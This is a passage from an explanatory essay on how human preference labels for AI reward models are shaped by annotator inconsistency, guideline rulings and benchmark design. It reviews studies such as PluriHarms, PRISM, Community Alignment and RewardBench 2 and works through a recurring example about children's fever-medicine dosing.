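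The evidence about wording is more convincing. One researcher judged three PluriHarms pairs to be the same request in different words, yet 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points between the two wordings. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a close paraphrase at 0. It seems unlikely that a considered view would produce both ratings.

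### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistency affects the final verdicts. They had three language models sort the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each annotator and theme:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of her ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of a random set of her ratings}}$$

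A low ratio means an annotator gives similar ratings to prompts on the same theme. Annotators below the median ratio rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than annotators above it. The researchers also simulated small projects by drawing five annotators per prompt and taking their majority verdict, with 50 as the threshold for "harmful". They report that removing the high-inconsistency annotators reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

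According to an appendix, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when panels were drawn from only the more consistent half of annotators instead of from all of them, and on 11 when panels were drawn from only the less consistent half. Some borderline prompts would probably flip with any change of panel, so removing a random half of annotators would be a useful comparison.

A bigger problem is that the ratio doesn't measure whether people repeat their answers. It measures how much their ratings vary across different prompts on one theme, and people can have good reasons for that. Suppose that two annotators rate five prompts about drugs, and that a random set of either one's ratings has an expected variance of 900:

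| Annotator | Ratings | Average | Inconsistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks everything about drugs as harmful | 85, 90, 90, 90, 95 | 90 | 0.01 |
| Thinks adults should get frank information but children shouldn't | 10, 30, 50, 80, 90 | 52 | 1.24 |

The second annotator has an unusual but coherent view and might give the same ratings next month. The filter would penalize her for her high ratio and favor the first annotator, who may not have read past the word "drugs". This could also explain part of the link between consistency and strictness, since someone who rates nearly everything on a theme as harmful has a high average and a low variance.

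Ghafouri and colleagues partly acknowledge this danger. They say that excluding people may discard valid labels and that some odd ratings could reflect "idiosyncratic value systems". They recommend reviewing flagged annotators before removing them, or giving their labels less weight instead. They also found that demographic, political and psychological traits barely predicted the ratio. This makes it less likely that the filter disproportionately excludes a particular group, but people with the same background can hold very different views. They didn't test whether the filtered annotators would stand by their ratings, and they leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

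*PluriHarms* gives some reason to think that the ratings reflect real disagreement. Methods that adapted to individual annotators predicted ratings significantly better than methods that assumed a consensus, which would be hard if most ratings were random. However, part of that gain could come from learning that some people habitually use the top of the scale.

Real repeats would be a fairer basis for filtering, because an annotator with an unusual view could show that she meant it by giving the same answer again. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between. For 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add only $250 to a budget of $5,000.

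### Asking for personal opinions

A project can also try to get closer to personal preferences by not telling annotators what makes a response good. PRISM took this approach. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, including samples meant to match the populations of the UK and the US. Participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models on subjects they chose, some about their values or about controversial topics. They therefore scored answers to their own questions, as if the parent in the fever example were the annotator.

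People's scores differed even when they asked much the same question, such as whether God exists. Model rankings were also unstable. In random samples of 100 participants, any of the top ten models had a fair chance of coming first. Among US participants, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being someone's favorite when shown with three others, which is well above the 25% expected from random picks but not a majority.

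Before the conversations, participants had also said how important they considered qualities such as factual accuracy and safety. Their answers correlated only weakly with their ratings of the same qualities in their favorite responses, and with their reasons for choosing those responses. Kirk and colleagues think the conversations, the models or the design of the task may be responsible. The weak correlations would also be consistent with people constructing their preferences as they answer. Whatever the cause, a project without a guideline has to decide whether to trust what people say they value in general or what they choose in a particular case.

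PRISM's slider adds noise, and two people who like a response equally may rate it 70 and 85. All participants spoke English, and the sample was disproportionately white, Western and educated.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Community Alignment, a larger, multilingual dataset from Meta with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Under the heading "Personal Opinion Only", the instructions tell annotators not to consider what the company might value. This rules out the guesswork that Miceli and colleagues saw in Buenos Aires, where the team tried to work out what the client wanted, but it doesn't help annotators who have no opinion.

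At least ten people labelled each of more than 2,500 sets of responses. Ten labels are enough to distinguish broad agreement from a real division, but not to measure the division precisely. Ten people drawn from an evenly divided population will often split 7–3. About 44% of the annotations include a written explanation.

In a separate survey, Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in the same countries to choose between responses that reflected different values, such as religious or secular comfort after a loss. Choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts in English, and the models' answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

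Annotators can only choose from the responses they see. If both answers to the fever question name a dose, an annotator who would rather the assistant asked for the child's age can't show it. Zhang and colleagues therefore had a model write four responses that deliberately represented diverse values. On their test prompts, the share of response sets with at least one response reflecting traditional values rose from 15% to 60%.

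### Comparing opinions with guided labels

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) show why it is risky to assume that a guideline caused the difference between these datasets and one made under it. They used a method that automatically finds ways in which paired responses differ, such as tone or formatting, then tested which of these differences predicted people's choices in seven datasets.

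A result from Anthropic's 2022 data bears directly on the fever question. Responses that gave direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question had a predicted win rate 7 percentage points higher, after adjusting for length. This fits Anthropic's instructions, which discouraged unnecessary questions in the example about the dog and the cat. Impatient crowdworkers could also have produced the same pattern without any instructions.

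Other preferences reversed from one dataset to another. Anthropic's annotators tended to reject responses that complied with violent or illegal requests. On LMArena, a public website where users vote on responses to their own prompts, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 points. Anthropic's guideline on harm could contribute to this gap, as could differences in the people, prompts and models.

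Even the same instruction can produce quite different data. Participants in both PRISM and Community Alignment were asked to start conversations about their values. Movva and colleagues found that responses in PRISM differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer, while those in Community Alignment differed more in content. This is probably because PRISM's responses came from 21 models, while Community Alignment's came from one model prompted for diverse answers.

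Opinion datasets can show how much people disagree, which considerations matter to them, and whether labels from a guided project differ from the choices of some other population. To find out how much of any difference is due to the guideline, researchers would need similar people to label the same pairs with and without it.

### How annotators read before choosing

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 people relabel 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, with three people labeling each pair. The annotators were new and worked alone, using instructions adapted from Anthropic's. Their choices matched the original labels 59% of the time.

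The new annotators had low agreement with each other (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25). If they picked each response about equally often, this means they agreed on roughly 62% of choices. They therefore matched the original crowdworkers nearly as often as they matched one another, which suggests that most of these labels didn't depend on an interpretation known only to Anthropic's team. The comparison could still have missed rulings on a few hard cases, especially since annotators disagreed so often on ordinary pairs.

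The study mainly examined how people read. Participants had to move the mouse over blurred text to reveal the words. In 54% of cases they left a prompt or response and later went back to it, most often to the response they ended up choosing.

Annotators who agreed with each other re-read more often, while those who disagreed went back and forth between the two responses more often and read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. De Langis and colleagues interpret re-reading as careful review and going back and forth as indecision.

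That is plausible, but the study can't show that making annotators re-read would improve their labels. Some pairs may be easier both to check and to agree on. An annotator who hesitates for a long time may have no view, or strong views on both sides.

Participants often chose a response before they finished reading. They skipped more words in the rejected response than in the chosen one, mostly near the end. If a response gave a dose and only then warned that the dose depended on age, some annotators might reject it without seeing the warning. Their label would be the same as that of an annotator who read the warning and still preferred the other response.

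### Testing a label against itself

In many datasets, annotators rate how strongly they prefer a response, and developers want to know whether strong preferences are more trustworthy. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) tested this in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* using HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's dataset of human comparisons, in which annotators score each preference from 1 (slight) to 3 (strong).

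The researchers set aside one annotator's judgment on a pair and looked at the others. If the others all favored the same response, the researchers averaged their strength scores and checked whether the missing annotator had favored it too:

| Average strength of the other annotators | Judgments tested | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
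| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Preference strength predicts agreement, although there was little room for improvement. Khorasani and colleagues point out that the 100% figure applies only where the remaining annotators already agreed, and that it doesn't mean a strong preference is certain to be right.

The researchers also compared each combined label with the annotations that had produced it. Agreement was 100% at every strength except ties. They rejected this as a check because the labels aren't independent of the annotations. If three annotators give B scores of 3, 1 and 1, the combined label favors B, and comparing it with those scores only checks that they were combined correctly.

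Checking a majority label against the votes that produced it is circular validation, and it can make even meaningless labels look good. Suppose three annotators toss coins and the majority decides. The majority label will match 75% of their choices on average, because it matches all three when the coins agree and two of three when they don't. A fourth person tossing a coin would match it only 50% of the time.

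Setting an annotator aside avoids this circularity but, like OpenAI's test on left-out groups, it can't detect a ruling that everyone had received.

Another reason for caution about HelpSteer3 is how often its annotators seem to have agreed. The numbers in the audit are consistent with three annotators judging each of 2,467 pairs, agreeing unanimously on 2,349 and splitting two to one on the other 118. Any two annotators would then have agreed about 97% of the time, compared with 73% for InstructGPT. The pairs may have been easier, the annotators may have shared a clearer standard, or somebody may have removed disagreements before the release. If that meant dropping pairs with widely different scores, hardly any dissenters could remain where the other annotators had a strong preference, and the 100% would partly reflect the removal.

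### Records missing from released data

The audit can't settle this because the released scores don't show how they came to be so similar. Most public preference data lack the records that would explain the labels:

| Missing record | What nobody can work out without it |
|---|---|
| Rulings, with dates and the pairs they affected | Whether annotators agreed by themselves or followed an answer |
| Versions of the guideline | Whether two conflicting labels came from different instructions |
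| Questions from annotators | Which pairs the guideline failed to settle |
| Labels before adjudication | How much disagreement the final labels conceal |

Ghafouri and colleagues note that widely used RLHF datasets lack repeated items or dates, so researchers can't use them to measure non-attitudes. Anthropic's data had only one annotator per comparison, so it can't show where annotators disagree. PRISM and Community Alignment identify annotators by code, so researchers can at least study whether the same person chooses consistently.

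Suppose a released dataset has 20 versions of the fever question, all labelled B. Every annotator may have preferred B, but the guideline author may instead have ruled for B, an expert may have adjudicated a series of close votes, or a manager may have removed the people who kept choosing A. These histories would justify very different claims about what parents want, and no statistical method can distinguish between them using only the labels.

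Adding just the date of each label would help. If annotators chose B on 20 of the first 40 fever questions and on 39 of the next 40, something almost certainly changed in between. It could have been a ruling, a new guideline or a new team, but with dates a researcher would at least know which week to ask about.

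## Reading and validating a reward model

A reward model trained on labels like these gives every response a score, but the score doesn't show how the labels were decided, even if the dataset recorded it. The same score could come from a widely shared preference, a recent ruling or a mixture of old and new labels.

### What the reward gap records

Before the fever ruling, annotators split evenly, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of 0 between B and A. If 95% of them follow the ruling and pick B, the gap rises to ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19, or about 2.94, even if none of them has changed her mind about dosing advice.

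With equal numbers of labels from before and after the ruling, B wins (50 + 95) / 2 = 72.5% of the time, which gives a gap of about 0.97. This describes neither period. It depends on how early the guideline author answered the question:

| Labels made after the ruling | B's share of all labels | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 59% | 0.36 |
| 50% | 72.5% | 0.97 |
| 80% | 86% | 1.82 |
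| 100% | 95% | 2.94 |

A survey in which 72.5% of parents chose B would also produce a gap of 0.97, and nothing in the reward model would distinguish the two cases.

The gap doesn't measure how strongly people feel even when nobody has made a ruling. Write $d$ for how much better people find B and $s$ for the amount of noise in their choices:

$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d/s}}$$

Training can recover only the ratio $d/s$, where $s$ is the noise. If 55% of annotators pick B, the reward gap is 0.20. A clearer guideline that cut the noise to a tenth would raise the gap to 2.0 and B's share to 88%, even though $d$ hadn't changed. A hundred parents who all slightly prefer B would also produce a very large gap, while a hundred with strong preferences who split evenly would produce none. The gap is therefore better read as a measure of how much annotators agree than of how strongly they prefer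 B.

The size of the reward gap between answers A and B still affects the assistant. In the usual form of RLHF, with a penalty of weight $\beta$ for drifting from the starting model, the best possible assistant multiplies the starting model's odds of writing B rather than A by $e^{(r_B-r_A)/\beta}$. If A and B start out equally likely and $\beta$ is 0.5, a gap of 0.97 makes the assistant choose B over A 87% of the time, and a gap of 2.94 makes it 99.7%. Some developers instead generate several answers and keep the one with the highest reward, so any positive gap has the same effect.

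### What held-out accuracy shows

Developers usually test a reward model on labels that they kept out of training. In an invented project, 80% of the pairs are easy, and the model matches 90% of their labels. Rulings settled the other 20%, and there the model matches 95%. Its overall accuracy depends on whose labels the developer uses for the test:

| Source of the test labels | Easy pairs | Ruled pairs | Overall |
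|---|---|---|---|
| The same team | 90% | 95% | 91% |
| A team that has no rulings and splits evenly | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| A team that ruled the opposite way | 90% | 5% | 73% |

The 91% is a good estimate of how well the model predicts this team's labels, but it would be a poor one for anyone else's. The developer can't tell how poor without labels from outside the team.

The rulings also raised the model's accuracy by making the labels easier to predict. Before the rulings, no reward model could have matched more than about half the labels on the evenly split pairs, so overall accuracy would have been about 82%.

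Something close to the table's last row has happened in practice. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on votes from LMArena, whose users tend to vote against refusals. They then tested it on the safety section of RewardBench 2, a set of test questions for reward models, where the right answer is often to refuse. The model got 8.9% right, compared with 25% for guessing. A score that far below chance usually means the model has learned a consistent preference that the test's writers disagree with.

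When Movva and colleagues reversed 1,000 of the votes that most clearly favored unsafe answers over refusals, the safety score rose to 46.2% with no loss elsewhere. They call the original votes misaligned, which is fair if the goal is a safe assistant. But the votes may accurately record what those users wanted, so reversing them was in effect a ruling that the refusals should be preferred.

### Pairs that divide people

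If the gap between two responses' rewards reflects how settled the choice between them is, the gap should be small when people disagree about which is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two datasets whose makers had previously released only combined labels. Four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs in MultiPref, and three to five annotators scored the responses in each of about 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2.

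Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers read samples of these pairs to find out why. Length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. An underspecified prompt, like the parent's message that leaves out the child's age, contributed to 20% and 22%. Errors in the responses accounted for fewer than a quarter in either dataset.

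They then trained reward models on each dataset and checked whether a small gap in reward identified pairs with strong disagreement. On their measure, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Standard reward models, including two large ones released by other developers, scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority label made little difference.

So the arithmetic of the fever example holds only for a pair, or a family of similar pairs, with many labels. On an unfamiliar pair, the model has to extrapolate, and a large gap could come from a ruling, a widespread taste or something as superficial as length. People asked about that pair might still split evenly.

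Zhang and colleagues had some success with reward models that estimate the spread of opinion as well as the average. One type scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2 at finding strong disagreements, and it predicted people's choices as well as the standard models. Another reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2 with slightly lower accuracy. But these models can learn only from disagreement that remains in the labels. After the fever ruling, they would correctly predict that the team will agree, which a developer could easily mistake for agreement among parents.

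### What else a reward model learns

A reward model may also learn features of a dataset that have little to do with the quality of a response. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) looked for such features in PRISM and Community Alignment. For each dataset, they trained the same small reward model on 25 overlapping subsets. Each pair was in 20 subsets and missing from five, so they could compare how well the model predicted a label with and without having seen it. A large difference suggests that the model couldn't infer the label from the others and memorized it instead.

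In PRISM, which chatbot wrote a response was one of the strongest influences on the results. The reward model had learned to give high scores to the style of certain chatbots, and it did badly on unseen pairs where someone preferred a less popular chatbot's response. It also favored longer answers and had to memorize cases in which the shorter one won. Pairs that a participant had scored very differently were easy to predict once the model had trained on them, but a larger score difference barely made unseen pairs easier to predict.

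In Community Alignment, the model did poorly on unseen choices by people with no more than a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the model was memorizing a trait of this group. That is possible, but the same pattern would appear if the group's choices were less consistent, since a model can memorize erratic labels but can't predict them. The study reports associations rather than causes. It mostly used a model with about a billion parameters, though a smaller set of tests on a larger model gave similar results.

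A developer could adapt the method to rulings by training one reward model on all the labels and another without those that depend on the fever ruling, then comparing their gaps on new fever questions. If removing those labels reduces the gap from 2.9 to almost 0, the ruling is responsible for it. If the gap stays above 2, other labels already favored responses like B. The test requires one extra training run and a record of which labels the ruling affected.

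Some reward models have labeled parts, which should make them easier to interpret. ArmoRM combines 19 named scores, such as helpfulness, safety and verbosity, into one reward. To count as valid in an informal audit, a score had to, among other things, be higher for the response people had chosen in at least 65% of pairs. Only the readability score passed on 800 pairs from Anthropic's data, while 17 of the 19 passed on the original RewardBench. The verbosity score was higher for the chosen response in 39% of the pairs from Anthropic's data and in 95% of pairs selected because the responses differed mainly in verbosity.

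The first result looks worse than it is. When De Langis and colleagues had new people relabel some of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, the new labels matched only 59% of the original choices, so most human judges would probably have failed the audit too. Anthropic's data also mix choices of the more helpful response with choices of the less harmful one, and a single named score can't be expected to predict both. The results depend at least as much on how people made the test labels as on what ArmoRM learned.

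### Where benchmarks get their answers

Public benchmarks let developers compare reward models on the same questions, but their designers have to decide what counts as a correct answer. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) prioritized correctness over popularity and avoided human preference votes because such votes are subjective. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, and in most sections a reward model has to score one good response above three bad ones.

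| Section | How the researchers identified the good response |
|---|---|
| Factuality | Two AI models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had to agree |
| Precise instructions | A program checked whether the response obeyed, for example by avoiding the letter "u" |
| Math | The most common answer from several AI models, which the researchers then checked |
| Safety | GPT-4o applied written rubrics, and the researchers checked every example |
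| Focus | A model produced the bad responses by deliberately straying from the prompt |
| Ties | The researchers wrote questions with several right answers and checked the responses |

*Preference Proxy Evaluations*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, is a benchmark that covers human votes and correctness in separate parts. The first part has 16,038 votes from 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena), who, unlike annotators on a project, had no rulings to follow. The second has 2,555 prompts from tests with checkable answers, and 32 responses to each prompt.

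On the harder prompts, the best AI judge in the original results matched only 68.6% of the votes, while a baseline that used only length matched 59.8%. Some of the remaining error must come from voters disagreeing with each other, so 68.6% on these votes could be better evidence about users than 91% on one team's labels.

Frick and colleagues also used nine reward models to train nine versions of a chatbot and had people compare the results. Accuracy on the votes was a better predictor of which chatbots people preferred than accuracy on the checkable questions. A reward model's score in its weakest categories was often a better guide than its average, perhaps because training exploits the reward model's errors. Nine models are too few for precise conclusions, but the finding about weak categories is a good reason to report accuracy on ruled pairs separately. Their paper, *How to Evaluate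 Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), also found that among top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after training.

Benchmark designers often leave out questions that people might reasonably disagree about. Malik and colleagues dropped about 30% of the factuality items because the two AI models disagreed on them. They also excluded debatable kinds of safety question, including "underspecified queries", a category that would probably cover the fever question. In the section on precise instructions, all four responses to a prompt come from the same model because it wasn't clear whether a good answer that breaks an instruction should beat a poor one that follows it.

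NVIDIA also left pairs with high disagreement out of its original HelpSteer2 release. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether assistants apply a user's stored preferences only where they fit. For example, an assistant should ignore a taste for jokes when the user is writing to a court clerk. The annotators followed a guideline, and the researchers removed cases on which people from different cultures might disagree.

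These choices are sensible, because a test with contested answers is unfair. But they make a high score weak evidence of how well a reward model judges hard cases. Leading reward models scored above 90% on RewardBench 2's safety section in 2025, but those results cover only the questions left after filtering.

Keeping only items on which annotators are unanimous removes nearly all the open questions and keeps most of those that a guideline author has settled with a ruling. If five annotators each have an even chance of picking A or B, they are unanimous only 2 × 0.5⁵ = 6% of the time. If each follows a ruling for B 95% of the time, they all pick B 0.95⁵ = 77% of the time. Anyone who later reads the dataset will find fever questions with unanimous labels and assume that the answer was obvious.

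### Recovering rules from labels

If nobody recorded the rulings, a researcher might try to infer them from the labels. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) does this with a language model. In constitutional AI, a model judges responses by a written list of principles, called a constitution. The inverse method infers such a list from existing judgments.

A model first reads each pair and suggests principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups similar suggestions and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each principle to the whole dataset, and the researchers keep the principles that predict the most labels correctly. Finally, a model judges pairs using only the finished list, and the researchers count how many of the original choices it reproduces.

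To check that the method wasn't just repeating the model's own preferences, the researchers reversed all the labels in one dataset. Without a list of principles, GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed labels. With a list recovered from 65 other pairs, it matched 66%. Lists also failed to transfer between people with different tastes. One group of PRISM participants seemed to want concise answers and another more detail, and each group's list worked better on that group's own choices.

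Movva and colleagues' method starts from the responses and describes the differences between them with 32 features per dataset, about four of which apply to any given pair. Across the datasets, these features achieved an average of 67% of a full reward model's improvement over chance. In Community Alignment, about 60% of the explanations people gave matched at least one feature that applied to the pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen features that didn't apply. The method found more statistically reliable preferences than Inverse Constitutional AI, including LMArena users' dislike of refusals, which the other method missed.

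Either method might recover a principle such as "prefer the response that asks for missing information" from labels made after the fever ruling. That would be useful, especially if the principle wasn't in the guideline, but it wouldn't show whether annotators already held the principle or learned it in the chat room. Findeis and colleagues say that their principles only correlate with people's choices, and that several different lists may explain the same labels equally well.

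Both methods may overlook narrow rulings. By default, Inverse Constitutional AI discards any principle that applies to less than 10% of the data. This avoids overly specific rules but would also discard a principle about children's medicine. Movva and colleagues' 32 features have to cover an entire dataset. A researcher looking for rulings would do better to analyze labels from different months or teams separately and look for principles that appear in only one set.

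### Freedom to interpret written principles

Annotators still have to interpret principles that were written down in advance. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) use the term "alignment discretion" for the freedom annotators have in deciding which response is better. In one of their examples, a user feels tired and has trouble concentrating, and the principles are that an assistant should be accurate, refer people to experts and avoid making them anxious. Each ordering of the principles favors a different reply, from a list of frightening diagnoses to a reassuring suggestion to see a doctor.

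Like annotators, judges have discretion when principles conflict. But judges' decisions build up slowly and other people can review them, while a trained model can repeat an annotator's interpretation in millions of conversations. When the guideline author rules on a hard case, discretion shifts from the annotators to the author, so the annotators can be very consistent while their labels still depend heavily on one person's judgment.

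Buyl and colleagues measured which principles annotators prioritized in two safety datasets, one of them Anthropic's. They conclude that annotators had too much discretion and often used it arbitrarily, choosing against the principles. That conclusion depends on having the right list of principles. An annotator who followed an unrecorded ruling to favor responses that ask for a child's age could seem arbitrary to a researcher whose list included only accuracy and reassurance.

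Reward models trained on the labels could closely reproduce the annotators' priorities, but language models trained with RLHF didn't necessarily do so. A developer who has validated a reward model therefore still needs to test the assistant trained with it.

Detailed specifications also leave room for interpretation. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that put two values in conflict, such as a demand that the model promise, without qualification, that moving to the cloud will halve a company's costs. They collected answers from twelve models. They also had three AI judges decide whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's published Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave.

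All three judges had the complete text, yet any two agreed only about 70% of the time (kappa 0.42). Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to different readings of the principles. The requests were difficult by design, so the judges would presumably agree more often on ordinary ones.

The measured violation rate depended heavily on how the researchers combined the judges' verdicts. Among the requests that divided OpenAI's models most, all five models counted as breaking the specification on 9.7% of requests if a majority of judges had to find a problem, and on 49.4% if one judge was enough. Any project that settles disagreement between AI judges by majority vote faces the same choice.

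*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tests two remedies for ambiguous rules, both borrowed from law. The first is to instruct a model to follow a particular method of interpretation, as courts do when they read a statute. The second is to rewrite a rule repeatedly until it produces more consistent judgments. Both showed some promise. The second resembles how a guideline author revises a guideline after annotators ask a difficult question, except that the revisions are guided by consistency among AI judges instead of annotators' questions.

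### AI judges and rubrics

When an AI judge labels with a written rubric, the negotiation mostly moves from the annotators' chat room to decisions about the rubric. People still have to write it, decide what to do when it gives a bad answer, and choose which model applies it.

When a rubric doesn't cover a case, the judge relies on tendencies it learned in training. Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Diverging Preferences*. An AI judge declared a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs on which people disagreed, about as often as when they agreed. When people disagreed over whether an assistant should comply with or refuse a request, the judge favored the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. On underspecified prompts, it gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to responses that covered several possible meanings and 6.9 to those that asked the user to clarify.

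Without further instructions, a similar judge might well prefer a third answer to the fever question, one that lists doses for several ages. If the developer added a line to the rubric requiring the assistant to ask for the age first, B would probably win. Whoever edits the rubric would then be making the fever ruling again.

Developers often refine such instructions by comparing the judge's choices with labels they trust. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses 500 cases from RewardBench 2 to develop a judge's written guidance and tests the guidance on the rest. It also classifies the mistakes of rubric-based judges, with a separate category for those that the rubric didn't cause. That category is useful because rewriting a clear rubric won't help a judge that misreads the response. But with this method, the reference labels shape the guidance in place of a guideline author. If they came from a team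 with its own rulings, the improved guidance will tend to reproduce those rulings.

AI judges make this process easier to inspect. A developer can run the same judge on the same 10,000 pairs with the old rubric and then the new one, and see which labels changed and how many. None of the fieldwork on human annotators could provide that number, because a human team can't forget a ruling on request.

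Running more copies of one judge adds little, because the copies share nearly all their errors. Judges from different companies are more independent, although they may have learned from similar data. People who haven't seen the rubric are still the better check on whether users would agree with it.

### Choosing a test for the purpose

The right labels for testing a reward model depend on what the developer wants to say about it:

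| Question | Test labels | A good result |
|---|---|---|
| Does it follow our policy? | Gold labels from the guideline author, grouped by ruling | High accuracy on every ruling, including cases just outside it |
| Does it predict what users prefer? | New choices by users who haven't seen the rulings | Predicted percentages close to the real ones |
| Does it measure a general concept, such as harmfulness? | Labels from several teams that settled their hard cases separately | It agrees with outside teams about as often as they agree with each other |

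To test whether a reward model follows a policy, a developer needs new cases for each ruling. For the fever ruling, some cases should clearly call for asking the child's age, such as when a parent mentions a toddler but gives no exact age. Others should fall just outside the ruling, such as when the parent has already said that the child is six. Asking again would only cause delay, so a reward model that still favors the question has learned too broad a rule.

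Twenty pairs per ruling would catch serious failures but not small ones. If passing requires 18 correct answers, a model that is right 90% of the time passes 68% of the time, and one that is right 75% of the time passes 9% of the time. Testing 100 rulings would take 2,000 gold labels, or about 100 hours of the guideline author's time at three minutes per label.

To test what users prefer, a developer should compare percentages as well as winners. Suppose the reward model's scores for the two responses to the fever question differ by 2.94, which predicts that 95% of people will pick B, but only 60% of parents do. A test against the majority would mark the model correct because it favors the more popular response. But its average penalty on the parents' labels, using the training formula, is 1.23, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives each response a 50% chance and 0.67 for the best possible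 model. The reward model is far too confident, and an assistant trained on it would almost never write the answer that 40% of parents wanted.

About 100 parents would be enough to estimate the percentage on one question to within ten points. A test of 50 hard cases would need 5,000 choices, or about 250 hours of people's time. Asking some of the questions again later would show how many parents had a settled view.

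A concept such as harmfulness shouldn't depend on which team defined it. But Lee and colleagues' pairs of researchers arrived at six different ideas of an informative reply, so a developer should expect separate teams to disagree about harm too. The rate at which outside teams agree with one another is a realistic target for the reward model. If they agree on 80% of pairs of replies and the reward model agrees with them on 79%, it does about as well as another team would. If it agrees on only 73%, it may have learned the original team's rulings or it may be inaccurate, and its scores on the pairs that team ruled on would help show which.

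The developer could also train on labels from several teams. If four of six guideline authors ruled for B and two for A, and 95% of annotators followed their own author, B would win 65% of the time. The reward gap would be 0.62 instead of 2.94. The scores would then reflect that reasonable people differ on the case. This requires six guideline authors who don't consult each other, but no more labels in total.

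### Keeping track of rulings

These tests are easier if the project keeps records that most public datasets lack, such as guideline versions and dated rulings, and stores the number of any ruling behind a label with that label. The developer can then train the reward model with and without the labels based on a ruling, and report accuracy separately for pairs decided by a ruling and for all other pairs.

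Recording this takes annotators little time. In a project with 30,000 labels, if a tenth depend on a ruling and noting its number takes ten seconds, the total is a little over eight hours. Maintaining the log takes more work, because someone has to write each ruling clearly enough to apply, decide whether it replaces an earlier one and find the labels it affects. Checking 300 old fever labels at three minutes each would take another 15 hours.

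The log will also be incomplete. An annotator who has applied the fever ruling for a month may come to see it as common sense and stop citing it, so the recorded number of ruled pairs will be too low. Strict targets and per-item pay would make this worse. Developers could hide a few known fever questions among the ordinary work to estimate how many citations are missing.

A separate score for ruled pairs is noisy when the set is small. A set that developers use repeatedly to improve the model also stops being a fair test, so they need new cases from time to time. Developers may be reluctant to publish rulings on dangerous subjects because the details could help people evade safeguards. In that case they could publish the number of rulings, the share of labels affected and the separate scores, and let an outside auditor read the rulings themselves.

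### When conformity is the goal

A developer may reply that it never wanted the labels to measure annotators' own opinions. It is responsible for what its assistant tells a frightened parent and has good reasons to want the same careful answer every time. Most people wouldn't want a vote to decide how much medicine is safe for a small child. If the guideline author consulted pediatric nurses and ruled for B, annotators who followed the ruling did their job.

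This is a good defense of using the ruling as a training target, because the annotators' role is then what Coyne calls extension. For this purpose, 91% is the right accuracy to report in the invented project, and the 73% accuracy on an opposing team's labels isn't evidence against the model.

But it doesn't justify calling the result human preference. That phrase suggests people were free to choose otherwise, and it makes a company's policy sound like a discovery about the public. It also makes the policy harder to question. If a parent objects that the assistant should have given a dose immediately, the developer can cite the risk of an overdose or the nurses' advice, but not the 95% of annotators who picked B, because they were following the ruling the parent is objecting to.

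No preference label is free of influence, since even PRISM's participants had a slider and a suggested topic. "Human preference" is therefore always a loose description, but fresh labels from users can show how loose it is in a given case. If users and annotators differ by a point or two, the phrase does little harm. On the fever question, where 95% of annotators and 60% of parents choose B, the developer should report both figures and explain that the assistant follows the annotators.
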